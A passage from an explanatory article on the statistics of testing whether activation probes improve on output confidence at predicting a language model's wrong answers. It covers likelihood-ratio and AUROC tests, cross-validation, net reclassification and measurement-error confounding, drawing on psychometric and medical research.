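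Range restriction can distort tests of probes in a similar way. Take the first row of the earlier table, with output confidence as the first test and a probe as the second. Suppose a filter withholds low-confidence answers, which reduces the standard deviation of confidence among the remaining answers to 60% of its original value. If the relationships are linear, the R² for confidence alone falls from 0.25 to 0.107, while the probe's ΔR² rises from 0.094 to 0.112. The probe then seems to double the R² on the remaining answers, although it adds less than 40% on the full set. Each figure can be correct for its own set of answers, but a reader who applies it to the other set will misjudge the probe. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily than employers can, because they can still grade the answers a filter would withhold, whereas employers can't observe the job performance of applicants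 they rejected.

### Clinics: inkblots, interviews and questionnaires

Garb's 1984 review covered several kinds of information that clinicians use to assess patients. Biographical data and the MMPI, a long questionnaire about personality and symptoms, improved predictions in some settings. The Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, gave inconsistent results. Judges who already had the transcript of an interview made no better assessments when they also had the videotape. This comparison is much like the one between a model's text and its activations.

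Psychologists argued over the Rorschach for years. In 1999 James Wood and colleagues wrote that data collected by Gregory Meyer did not show that the inkblots added anything to the MMPI-2, the questionnaire's revised version. Meyer, who later co-wrote the 2003 review, replied in *On the Science of Rorschach Research* that the same data did show an addition, and that the procedures Wood's group recommended for testing incremental validity had complications of their own. Psychologists also had no agreed standard for how large a gain must be to matter to clinicians. Garb's conclusion that the results are inconsistent seems the safest, since a test can add to predictions of one outcome and not another.

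A test may clearly improve a regression's predictions without helping a clinician, because a regression applies its weights the same way every time, while people combine test results less consistently. Hunsley and Meyer therefore treat the accuracy of test-informed judgements as a separate question that needs its own experiments. In a 1981 experiment, six trainee doctors diagnosed thirteen neurological patients from case histories, physical examinations and medical tests, and in half the cases they also saw the patient's MMPI results. Their diagnoses were significantly more accurate with the MMPI, but the evidence is weak because there were so few doctors and patients.

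A test's price can matter as much as its accuracy. Lewis Goldberg compared commercial personality inventories with free ones written to measure the same traits, and the early results gave no clear sign that the commercial versions added anything. An activation probe is like the commercial inventory, and output confidence is like the free one.

### Applying the rules to a probe

When researchers use hierarchical regression to test a probe, they should enter output confidence and any other signals the overseer already has first, and the probe last. Any predictive variance the probe shares with the existing signals then counts towards those signals. This test is strict but fair, because the overseer will have those signals with or without the probe. Hunsley and Meyer warn against stepwise regression, in which software chooses the order from the correlations in the sample. A small chance difference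 in the sample could put the probe first, and all the predictive variance it shares with confidence would then count towards the probe.

The criterion has to be independent of the measures that predict it. If teachers rate pupils' intelligence after seeing their IQ scores, the IQ test will predict the ratings too well. This is called criterion contamination. Hunsley and Meyer describe a subtler version, in which a diagnosis is based on interviews with parents. Parents' questionnaire ratings will then predict the diagnosis better than they should, and teachers' ratings will seem to add less than they do.

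For language models, the danger is greatest when another model grades the answers. If the grader tends to mark hesitant wording as wrong, any monitor that detects hesitation will look more accurate than it is. A probe trained on the grader's labels can also learn to predict the grader's mistakes, and the fused model will then show a gain that is useless to an overseer. If researchers instead count an answer as wrong when it differs from most of the model's other samples, agreement among samples will predict these "errors" by construction, and the probe will have little to add.

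Even without contamination, a hiring test can predict one criterion well and another badly, as the probes for planted arithmetic mistakes did. Most hiring studies use supervisors' ratings to measure performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) cites research on salespeople in which cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. An ability test might therefore add a good deal to a prediction of ratings but almost nothing to a prediction of sales.

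Researchers must also measure the gain on cases they did not use for fitting. Adding a measure to a regression cannot lower its R² on the data used to fit it, even if the measure is a column of random numbers. With 100 cases, 20 random measures produce an R² of about 0.20 on average. Probes are especially prone to overfitting because they often have more weights than there are graded answers. A linear probe can then usually match its training labels perfectly, whatever the activations contain. If researchers fit the second regression to the probe's scores on its own training answers, the regression will give those scores far too much weight.

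Cross-validation avoids this. The researchers divide the answers into, say, five parts, train the probe on four and use it to score the fifth. They repeat this until every answer has an out-of-fold score, which is a score from a probe that wasn't trained on that answer. They fit the baseline and the fused model using these scores, then compare the two on a further set of answers that weren't used in any of the fitting.

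The baseline should match what people use in practice. Schmidt and Hunter's gains apply to an employer who has only an ability test. An employer who already interviews applicants and checks their integrity needs a different calculation, as Sackett and colleagues' six-method comparison shows. A weak or badly measured baseline can make a probe look useful. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that unreliable measures can make false claims of incremental validity very common. Haynes and Lench (2003), writing about clinical tests, add that the decision to adopt a measure depends on the size of the gain and on the cost and clinical usefulness of the new data.

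The test cases should also have a realistic proportion of errors. Anne Anastasi, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, warned that even a valid test will add very little when the event it predicts is very rare or very common. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed and average one standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Its R² is 0.14 if 20% of answers are wrong, but only 0.01 if 1% are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.76 in both cases.

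## Which statistical test shows that a gain is real?

Job performance varies along a scale, which suits ordinary regression. An answer is either right or wrong, so researchers use logistic regression instead, which predicts the probability p that the answer is wrong. As before, they fit two models:

Baseline: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c

Fused: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c + g·s

Here c is output confidence, s is the probe's score, and a, b and g are weights fitted to the data. A baseline with more signals has a weight for each. The models are nested, meaning the fused model becomes the baseline when g is zero. A gain is real only if g differs from zero for answers in general, not just in the sample.

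### The likelihood-ratio test

A model's likelihood, L, is the probability it gives to the whole set of observed outcomes. Like R², it cannot fall on the fitting data when researchers add a score, so the likelihood-ratio test compares the rise with what chance would produce:

G = 2 (ln L_fused − ln L_baseline)

If the score adds nothing and the sample is large, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added weight. With one added weight, G exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of samples, so a larger value is significant at the usual 5% level.

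G is twice the number of answers multiplied by the fall in log loss on the fitting data, using natural logarithms. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers and a probe that either raised an alarm or did not, a fixed weight for the alarm lowered log loss by 0.040 bits. If those answers were the fitting sample, G would be about 56. Fifty answers in the same proportions would give 2.8, which is not significant. The test measures the evidence that a gain exists, so with enough answers even a trivial gain will be significant.

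Some criteria are continuous, such as how improbable a model found the word that actually came next. Researchers can then use a partial rank correlation. They replace every value with its rank, compute the three correlations between the probe's score s, the criterion y and confidence c, and remove the part that runs through confidence:

r(s, y | c) = (r_sy − r_sc·r_cy) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_cy²))

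If confidence has a rank correlation of 0.5 with the criterion and the probe has one of 0.4, the probe's partial correlation with the criterion, controlling for confidence, depends on how strongly the probe and confidence correlate. It is 0.35 when they correlate at 0.2, but only 0.08 when they correlate at 0.7. Using ranks makes the result insensitive to extreme values and to the scale of each measure. But the formula removes only a linear relationship between ranks. If the relationship is curved, the formula doesn't fully remove the effect of confidence, and the remainder can be mistaken for a contribution from the probe.

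### Why a comparison of AUROCs can miss a real gain

Many researchers test the gain in AUROC directly, usually with a method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. DeLong's test divides the difference between two AUROCs by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. The standard error accounts for both monitors having scored the same cases.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, compared it with the likelihood-ratio test in simulated medical studies. Each study had 500 patients, an existing predictor and a new one. Both predictors were normally distributed, and their averages were up to 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients with the disease. The researchers fitted logistic models with and without the new predictor, ran both tests, and repeated this 2,000 times for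 each setting.

When the new predictor was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive in 4.3% to 5.9% of studies, close to the intended 5%. The false-positive rate of DeLong's test never exceeded 0.6%. Being this conservative reduces a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. The table shows the power of each test when the new predictor had a separation of 0.3 and no correlation with the existing one.

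| Separation of the existing predictor | Likelihood-ratio test | DeLong's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 53.3% |
| 0.2 | 91.0% | 41.4% |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 35.9% |

The same conflict occurs in real studies. Vickers and colleagues cite research on coronary heart disease in which adding interleukin-6, a protein in the blood, significantly improved a regression that already included age, cholesterol, blood pressure and other standard risk factors (p = 0.03). AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.783, but the increase was not statistically significant. A reader could conclude that interleukin-6 adds information or that it doesn't, depending on which test they relied on.

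Running both a regression test of the new marker and a test of the difference in AUROCs adds little, because they address nearly the same question. *Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* (2017) describes running one after the other as a common routine, and cites a proof by Margaret Pepe and colleagues that "no association, given the existing predictors" and "equal AUROCs" are equivalent hypotheses.

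Vickers and colleagues went too far in blaming the AUROC comparison itself. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) argued that the simulations had misused DeLong's test, which assumes two finished models and a separate set of test cases. Vickers's team had refitted the models in every simulated study and tested them on the data used for fitting. With fixed models and new cases, Chen's team found a false-positive rate close to 5%. They also found that the likelihood-ratio test can be too lenient in small samples. With 15 existing predictors, it gave false positives in 10.3% of simulations with 90 cases and 5.5% with 960.

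On separate test data, DeLong's test compares the two models as trained, which is slightly different from testing the weight g that unlimited data would give, as the likelihood-ratio test does. A probe could hold real information and still fail to improve a fused model trained on too few answers. An overseer deciding whether to install a particular monitor needs the result for the trained models.

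### Strong baselines leave little room

A real contribution can also produce a tiny gain in AUROC because the baseline is already good. Chen and colleagues give the formula for scores that are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups:

AUROC = Φ(√(D/2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D is the square of the separation between the groups, measured in standard deviations. When measures are independent within each group, their squared separations add up. A marker with a separation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to D, but how much this raises AUROC depends on what the AUROC was before the marker was added.

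| Baseline AUROC | AUROC with the marker | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 0.75 | 0.777 | 0.027 |
| 0.85 | 0.863 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.004 |

In the cybersecurity results for Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's conditional gain was 18 times as large on multiple choice as on recalling identifiers, but the baseline AUROC was about 0.82 on multiple choice and 0.99 on identifiers. Under the normal model, the gains correspond to independent markers with separations of 0.67 on multiple choice and 0.74 on identifiers, so the probe may have added about as much new information on identifiers as on multiple choice. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. The baseline misordered 18% of pairs on multiple choice and 1.1% on identifiers, and the probe removed 16% and 14% of those errors, respectively.

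The identifier gain is still small in practice, because few mistakes were left to correct. Researchers who compare gains across tasks or models should report each baseline's AUROC. Otherwise, they may conclude that a probe stopped working when only the baseline had improved.

### Net reclassification improvement

Frustration with small AUROC gains led Michael Pencina and colleagues to propose the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in 2008. It counts how many predictions move in the right direction when the new measure enters the model. Applied to wrong answers, it is

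NRI = [P(up | wrong) − P(down | wrong)] + [P(down | right) − P(up | right)]

"Up" means that the predicted risk of error rises. One version counts only moves between preset risk categories, such as from below 20% to above 20%. The continuous version counts any move, however small.

The continuous NRI can be high even when a model adds no information. In the same 1,000 answers, a baseline that doesn't use the probe predicts a 10% risk of error for the 800 high-confidence answers, 80 of which are wrong, and a 60% risk for the 200 low-confidence answers, 120 of which are wrong. A second model, also without the probe, changes these risks to 5% and 70%. Among wrong answers, 120 move up and 80 move down, which contributes 0.20. Among right answers, 720 move down and 80 move up, which contributes 0.80. The NRI is therefore 1.00, although the second model uses no new information, ranks the answers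 exactly as before and has a worse log loss (0.600 bits instead of 0.569).

Statisticians have found the same fault in more realistic settings. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* reports a simulation in which a model could "improve" by this standard on the model that generated the data. According to *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, a useless marker is likely to produce a positive NRI even on a large independent test set. *Net Reclassification Index* includes an example from Pepe and Janes (2013) in which adding a group of markers lowered AUROC by 0.012 on 9,581 validation cases, yet the continuous NRI was 0.129 (p < 0.001).

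Defenders reply that standard fitting methods automatically calibrate a model's average prediction, as Enserro and Miller (2025) note when summarizing the dispute in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*. That guarantee covers only the average prediction on the data used for fitting. Many readers also mistake NRI for a proportion, although it is a sum of two differences and can range from −2 to 2. A table showing how cases move between risk categories is more informative, particularly if an overseer has fixed in advance the risk at which an answer goes to a human. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* likewise finds such tables most useful when the categories already guide decisions. Weighing the benefits of those moves against their harms requires another measure, net benefit.

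### When the new measure has thousands of weights

Interleukin-6 is one number per patient, but a probe starts from thousands of numbers per answer. The likelihood-ratio test fails if researchers add them all to the regression, because its chi-square threshold comes from a theorem by Samuel Wilks that assumes the sample grows while the number of weights stays fixed.

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) show in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* that the test gives too many false positives when there are many predictors per case. They simulated 4,000 outcomes by coin flip and fitted a logistic regression to them using 1,200 columns of random numbers. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but far too many were small. At that ratio of 0.3 predictors per case, G is about 1.5 times as large as the theorem implies, so a test of one weight at the 5%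 level would give false positives about 11% of the time. Above 0.5 predictors per case, the regression can separate coin-flip outcomes perfectly, and no finite set of weights fits best. That would happen with activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, even with 32,000 graded answers.

Researchers avoid this by training the probe separately and adding only its score to the regression, so the test again concerns a single weight. But this works only with out-of-fold scores. *A study of pre-validation* (Höfling and Tibshirani, 2008) demonstrates this with data on 78 breast cancer patients. The data included six ordinary clinical predictors, comparable to output confidence, and the activity of 4,918 genes, comparable to activations. A penalised logistic regression reduced the genes to one score. When the scores came from a regression trained on the same patients, adding them to the clinical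 predictors gave a G of 39.33 (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰). With out-of-fold scores, G was 1.23 (p = 0.27), so nearly all the apparent gain came from reusing the data.

Reusing scores also harms the fused model. In *Pre-validation Revisited*, Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) simulated 300 people with 5,000 genetic variants each. On new data, a model built on reused scores had an R² of −0.29, worse than predicting the average for everyone, while a model built on out-of-fold scores had an R² of 0.70. So besides making a useless probe look valuable in the fitting sample, reuse can make a useful one look harmful on new answers.

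### From activations to a fused model, step by step

For a probe, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Set aside some questions for the final test. Divide the rest into, say, five folds, keeping all answers to the same question together.
2. Take four folds. Using cross-validation within them, choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small.
3. Train the probe with those settings and score the fifth fold. Repeat from step 2 for each of the other folds.
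4. Fit the baseline and the fused model using these out-of-fold scores.
5. Choose the settings once more and train a final probe on all five folds. Score the test questions and apply both models to them without refitting.

Feeding one model's out-of-fold scores to another is called stacking. The cross-validation in step 2 sits inside the larger cross-validation, so the procedure is nested. If researchers instead try every layer on all the answers and keep the best one, the held-out answers influence the probe, even if its weights are trained correctly. Höfling and Tibshirani make the same point about selecting genes. One method in their study used the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome, and they reselected those genes each time they left out a fold.

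If the baseline includes a trained text classifier, that classifier's scores must also be out-of-fold. Otherwise the baseline will rely too heavily on an overfitted classifier and do badly on the test questions, and the probe will seem to add more than it does.

Using out-of-fold scores does not make the ordinary significance test fully valid on the data used to fit the probes. Each answer's label helps train the probes that score other answers, so each score depends on the other answers' labels. In Höfling and Tibshirani's simulations with useless predictors, the ordinary test at the 5% level gave false positives up to 12.6% of the time. They proposed a permutation test instead. The researcher shuffles the high-dimensional data among the cases, leaves the outcomes and other predictors in place, and repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times to see how large a gain arises by chance. The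 applied studies examined in *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) had used the ordinary test.

Shuffling the activations is a poor fit for probes because it breaks their link with output confidence as well as with outcomes. The link with confidence is strong, since the model computes confidence from the activations. Shang and colleagues show that the permutation test can be invalid when the two sets of predictors are correlated. They instead use a parametric bootstrap, which keeps both sets unchanged and generates new outcomes from the baseline model alone. To test a probe that predicts wrong answers, a researcher would label each answer wrong with the probability the baseline gives it, retrain the probe on these artificial labels, record the gain, and repeat this many times. The activations add nothing in these data sets by design, so a real gain should exceed nearly all the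 artificial ones. In their simulations, this method had false-positive rates of 0% to 7% and detected at least 94% of real effects.

Medical researchers need such methods because patients are scarce. Researchers who test language models can often generate and grade more answers, so they can usually compare two fixed models on a separate test set, which avoids these complications.

### A confidence interval for the gain

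The most useful result on the test set is the size of the gain with a confidence interval. Enserro and Miller found in simulations that AUROC gains have a skewed distribution when the new marker is useless, so intervals based on the normal distribution can mislead. They recommend the percentile bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the data. Its intervals were sometimes wider than necessary, but it was the most reliable of the methods they compared.

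The simulated cases were all independent, but answers from a language model often aren't, because researchers may sample ten answers to each question or word each question in several ways. A hard question can then produce ten similar mistakes. With 500 questions, ten answers to each, and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 5,000 answers estimate the error rate about as precisely as 909 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 5,000 as independent is far too narrow.

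The remedy is to resample whole questions. From 500 test questions, the researcher draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes every answer to each question drawn. They compute the AUROC of the baseline and of the fused model on this resample and record the difference. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Using the same resample for both models makes the comparison paired. An unusually hard draw lowers both AUROCs, and much of that shared variation cancels out in the difference.

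This interval reflects only the choice of test questions. A probe trained on different answers might add more or less, and measuring that variation requires retraining it on new samples.

### Why t-tests across folds mislead

Researchers often skip the separate test set and instead run ten-fold cross-validation, compute the gain in each fold, and apply a t-test to the ten gains as if they came from ten independent experiments. But any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their data, and each test fold is also part of the other nine training sets. The gains are therefore correlated, and the t-test underestimates how much their average could vary.

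*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies in prominent journals that had compared models using cross-validation, and 97% had ignored the overlap between results. In simulations where neither model was better, t-tests at the 5% level found a difference about 19% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times with new random folds, which many guides recommend for stability, raised this to 77%, because the test treats 300 overlapping results as independent. Applying DeLong's test to the individual cross-validated scores did no better, with rates of 21% and 77%. Large effects would also pass a valid test, so a 19% false-positive rate doesn't mean that most of the published findings are wrong. But a conditional gain of 0.01 or less is much more likely to be a false positive.

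The corrected resampled t-test accounts for the overlap by assuming that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out in each. With ten folds, this divides the usual t statistic by about 1.45. Zeng's team found that the test mostly works but depends on that assumption. Their own method, SHARP, estimates the correlation from the data by splitting the cases into two halves and cross-validating within each. SHARP controlled false positives reliably, but it trains every model on half the data or less. The smaller training sets could understate what a probe adds, because a probe has thousands of weights and a baseline built on output confidence may have only two.

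## Can badly measured confidence create a false gain?

Researchers who control for output confidence often mean to control for the model's uncertainty about its answer, but output confidence measures that uncertainty imperfectly. A probe that detects only this uncertainty can still add a gain by capturing the part that confidence misses. That gain can pass a valid significance test and hold up on new answers, yet lead researchers to conclude falsely that the probe detects something other than uncertainty.

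### Ice cream and swimming pools

Westfall and Yarkoni use simulated data for 120 summer days to explain the problem. More people die in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, with a correlation of 0.49. Hot weather causes both, and the correlation falls to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. But suppose the researchers have only people's ratings of how hot the day felt, with a reliability of 0.40, which is typical of a single survey question. Controlling for the ratings lowers the correlation only to 0.33, and ice cream still seems to predict deaths "over and above" the heat. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious correlation in 92% of the runs.

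Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. Perrett and Kanopka (2026) point out in *Measurement Induced Confounding* that researchers often overlook the assumption that they have measured every confounding variable without error.

The next table shows how often an ordinary regression would wrongly show that a new measure adds information. In each row, the new measure is related to the outcome only through the variable the researchers are trying to control for, so a valid test would be wrong 5% of the time. The second column gives the new measure's correlation with the control and the control's correlation with the outcome, both before measurement error.

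| Cases | True correlations | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

More data makes the problem worse because it reduces sampling error but not the correlation that the noisy control leaves behind. In a small sample, random variation usually hides this leftover correlation, but in a larger one the test is more likely to detect it. With 30,000 cases and a reliability of 0.4, the leftover correlation is only about 0.015, yet the test detects it three times out of four.

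Anyone who checked the size of a 0.015 correlation would see that it matters little, but the spurious part can be much larger. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation is 0.01 and the average estimate is 0.22. Error rates usually peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. If all the measures are much less reliable than that, they barely correlate with anything, and the test rarely finds any effect.

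### Two readings of one quantity

A probe and a confidence score could both be noisy readings of a single quantity T, the model's uncertainty about its answer. Let ρ be the correlation between T and the criterion y, and let α_s and α_c be the reliabilities of the probe's score s and of confidence c. If the errors in the two measures are independent, each correlation shrinks by the square root of the reliabilities involved:

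r_sy = ρ√α_s,  r_cy = ρ√α_c,  r_sc = √(α_s·α_c)

Putting these into the formula for a partial correlation gives

r(s, y | c) = ρ√α_s·(1 − α_c) / √((1 − α_s·α_c)(1 − ρ²·α_c))

The probe's partial correlation with errors is zero if confidence is perfectly reliable (α_c = 1). Otherwise it is positive, even though the probe measures nothing new. With ρ = 0.6 and both reliabilities at 0.8, the numerator is 0.107, the denominator is 0.506, and the spurious partial correlation is 0.21. The table holds ρ at 0.6 and the probe's reliability at 0.8.

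| Reliability of confidence | Correlation of confidence with errors | Spurious partial correlation of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

At a reliability of 0.8, adding the probe raises R² by 0.032, from 0.288 to 0.320. This increase is within the range that Hunsley and Meyer consider a reasonable contribution for a third measure. A significance test would detect it in about 56% of samples of 100 answers and 96% of samples of 300.

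### How well do token probabilities measure uncertainty?

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variance that reflects what it is meant to measure. Token probabilities can therefore be unreliable measures of confidence even though software records them almost exactly. Similarly, a child's shoe size is an imperfect measure of height even if a shop records it without error.

Several things besides uncertainty affect an answer's log-probability, including the number of ways to word it. A model might be 90% sure that Darwin wrote a book but divide that 90% among "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" and "Charles Robert Darwin", so the answer it writes could have a probability of 50% or lower. Averaging the log-probability over tokens corrects for length but can hide one doubtful word among many predictable ones. When a model samples its answer, the log-probability describes that answer and may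 not show how much its other possible answers would have differed.

Miscalibration matters when it varies between questions. If a model overstates its probabilities more for law than for arithmetic, a law answer is less likely to be correct than an arithmetic answer with the same probability.

Token probabilities can also measure uncertainty about the wrong thing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tries to predict early in a chain of reasoning whether it will converge. It notes that entropy at the 50th token reflects uncertainty about the next token and carries little information about convergence.

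A probe trained on graded answers could avoid some of these errors by learning a pattern in the activations that accompanies doubt, however the model words its answer. It would then give a second, perhaps better, measure of the same uncertainty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained linear probes on the same activations to predict both whether an answer was correct and how confident the model would say it was. A probe that predicts correctness may therefore use the information behind the model's stated confidence.

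### How stable are the numbers themselves?

Running a model twice on the same text can give slightly different probabilities and activations. Chips round results as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with the number of other requests in the batch. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on each of several models and chips. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed, because the softmax function is flat at its extremes. Only about 1% of the probabilities they tracked varied by as much as 5%, but most of the tracked probabilities were close to zero.

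Probe scores are more stable, as long as the text stays the same. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on activations from three models, then changed the batch size and numerical precision. The table compares each probe's classifications of the same examples in two runs.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Changed, same generated text | Changed, different generated text | Correlation between scores |
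|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 1.000 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.990 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.961 |

Most of the changes after the prompt happened because rounding had led the model to write different words. With a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of the model's first generated tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. The average change in AUROC was never more than 0.0005, so a study that reported only AUROC would have missed the changed verdicts.

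Khatri's tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting spam. Probes for wrong answers usually separate their two classes less cleanly, so more of their classifications would probably change. Even so, rounding is a much smaller source of error than wording or length. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by recording the probabilities and activations in the same run, since those from separate runs may come from different answers.

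### Better prediction does not imply a new kind of information

The statistical tests described so far address only whether a probe improves prediction over a particular confidence score, not whether the activations hold something other than the model's uncertainty. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8, the probe improves prediction, and would also do so on new answers, because two noisy readings of a quantity are better than one. It does this even though the activations in that example hold nothing other than the model's uncertainty.

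Li and colleagues claim no more than that, and their results show how much the claim depends on the baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, the conditional gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when they added the model's full response to the baseline. Removing the probabilities and sampling signals increased the gain, but only because the baseline got worse, and the fused model got worse too.

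An overseer who only wants to catch more errors can use a probe without knowing what it measures. But if the probe only measures the model's uncertainty, a few extra samples might provide the same information without access to activations. The distinction matters even more for errors made with high confidence, because such a probe can flag an answer whose token probability overstated the model's confidence, but not one about which the model had no uncertainty.

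Two measures can each be significant when controlling for the other even if both reflect the same thing, though researchers sometimes take this result as proof that they differ. *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* (Feraco, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulation of 1,000 people. A single attitude determined both an explicit questionnaire score and an implicit reaction-time score, and neither score had any effect of its own on behaviour. Both were still significant predictors in the same regression (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 cases, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, this reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time.

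It is also a mistake to conclude that a probe beats confidence because the probe is significant in a joint regression and confidence isn't. One of two equally good measures can miss the significance threshold by chance. Depending on the sample size, this reasoning can have a false-positive rate above 50%. To find out which measure is better, researchers should test the difference between them directly.

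### Measuring uncertainty better

Controlling for several measures of confidence can shrink the false gain but may not remove it. If the measures' errors are independent, averaging six that each have a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.8. Reaching 0.95 would take 29 such measures, and even then the spurious partial correlation in the earlier example would be 0.07.

Top-token probability, entropy and log-probability have correlated errors because they all come from the same distribution. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) compares measures of this kind to two thermometers left in direct sunlight, which agree with each other more closely than with one in the shade. Repeated sampling is better because each answer can be worded differently, and researchers can group answers that mean the same thing. But if a model gives its main answer 70% of the time, ten samples estimate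 that share with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 84 samples, more than some overseers could collect for every answer.

Adding a control can also bias an estimate. Pargent (2025), in *If you have two measures of the same confounder*, simulated how pupils' confidence in mathematics affects their grades when ability influences both. The true effect was 0.3. With no control for ability, the estimate would be 0.70. Controlling for one noisy ability test reduced it to 0.395, and controlling for two reduced it to 0.380. But if less confident pupils gave up early on one of the tests, controlling for both gave 0.138, well below the true effect, because that test partly measured confidence. Controlling for verbal confidence could cause the same problem when testing a probe. If a model's verbal confidence partly depends on an internal error signal, controlling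 for that confidence removes some of the signal from the probe's apparent contribution. Researchers testing the predictive claim should still control for verbal confidence, because the overseer can use it.

Flexible recalibration handles curved relationships that an ordinary partial correlation doesn't fully remove. Researchers fit a curve or a small neural network that converts confidence into a predicted risk of error. Recalibration cannot add information that the confidence score lacks. On GPT-2, such a recalibration did not shrink the partial correlation that Carmichael found for a probe, but adding entropy as a further control did.

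### Modelling the error

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate an unobserved quantity from what several measures of it have in common. The regression then uses that estimate instead of the noisy scores. They tried this on data from 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires. Psychologists consider three of the traits essentially the same in both questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but in the structural models, the two versions of those three traits almost never did.

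These models require more data. To detect a true partial correlation of 0.1 in 80% of studies, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 800 cases when the control was measured without error and 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8. With a reliability of 0.4, they would probably have needed tens of thousands. The size of a gain is also harder to measure. In *R-squared change in structural equation models with latent variables and missing data*, Hayes (2021) explains that removing a variable can change the estimates for the rest of the model, and cites a researcher who calculated negative gains in R².

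The models also depend on causal assumptions. Psychologists have long debated whether implicit measures of prejudice add to what people report about themselves, and evidence that they do was crucial to their adoption, according to *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*. In 2025 Jordan Axt and colleagues fitted a structural model to data from more than 2,100 White Americans and found that implicit attitudes explained about 2.5% of the variance in discrimination beyond what explicit attitudes explained. Feraco reanalyzed the data with a general attitude that influenced both kinds of measure, and the implicit contribution was no longer significant (p = 0.23). The reanalysis shows that the conclusion depends on the assumed structure. It doesn't show that implicit measures add nothing, because two specific factors are too few to identify a general one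 without further assumptions. A model that treated confidence and a probe's score as separate causes of error would depend on its assumed structure in the same way.

### How unreliable would confidence have to be?

With only one confidence score, researchers can still work out how poor it would have to be to explain the probe's apparent contribution. Correcting for error in confidence divides both r_sc and r_cy by √α_c. The probe then contributes nothing beyond the model's uncertainty if r_sy = r_sc·r_cy / α_c, which gives a break-even reliability of

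α_c = r_sc·r_cy / r_sy

The probe's own reliability cancels out. In the earlier partial-correlation example, the correlation with the criterion was 0.5 for confidence and 0.4 for the probe. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the break-even reliability is 0.875, so a small amount of error in confidence could explain the probe's whole partial correlation. If they correlate at only 0.2, the break-even reliability is 0.25. Measurement error is not a plausible explanation in that case, because the model's uncertainty would have to predict errors perfectly.

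Westfall and Yarkoni propose a similar sensitivity analysis, in which researchers refit a structural model at a range of assumed reliabilities. In one test, scores for honesty and humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five other traits only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78. The estimated average reliability was 0.74, so they judged the evidence weak at best.

The break-even formula assumes that the error in confidence is unrelated to the probe's score and to the criterion, which may not hold for language models. For example, longer answers have lower total log-probabilities and often contain more mistakes. Researchers also need an estimate of the actual reliability to compare with the break-even value. They could get a rough one by correlating a model's confidence across reworded versions of the same questions, but this would miss any error that all the versions share.

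## Which baselines and controls should a probe have to beat?

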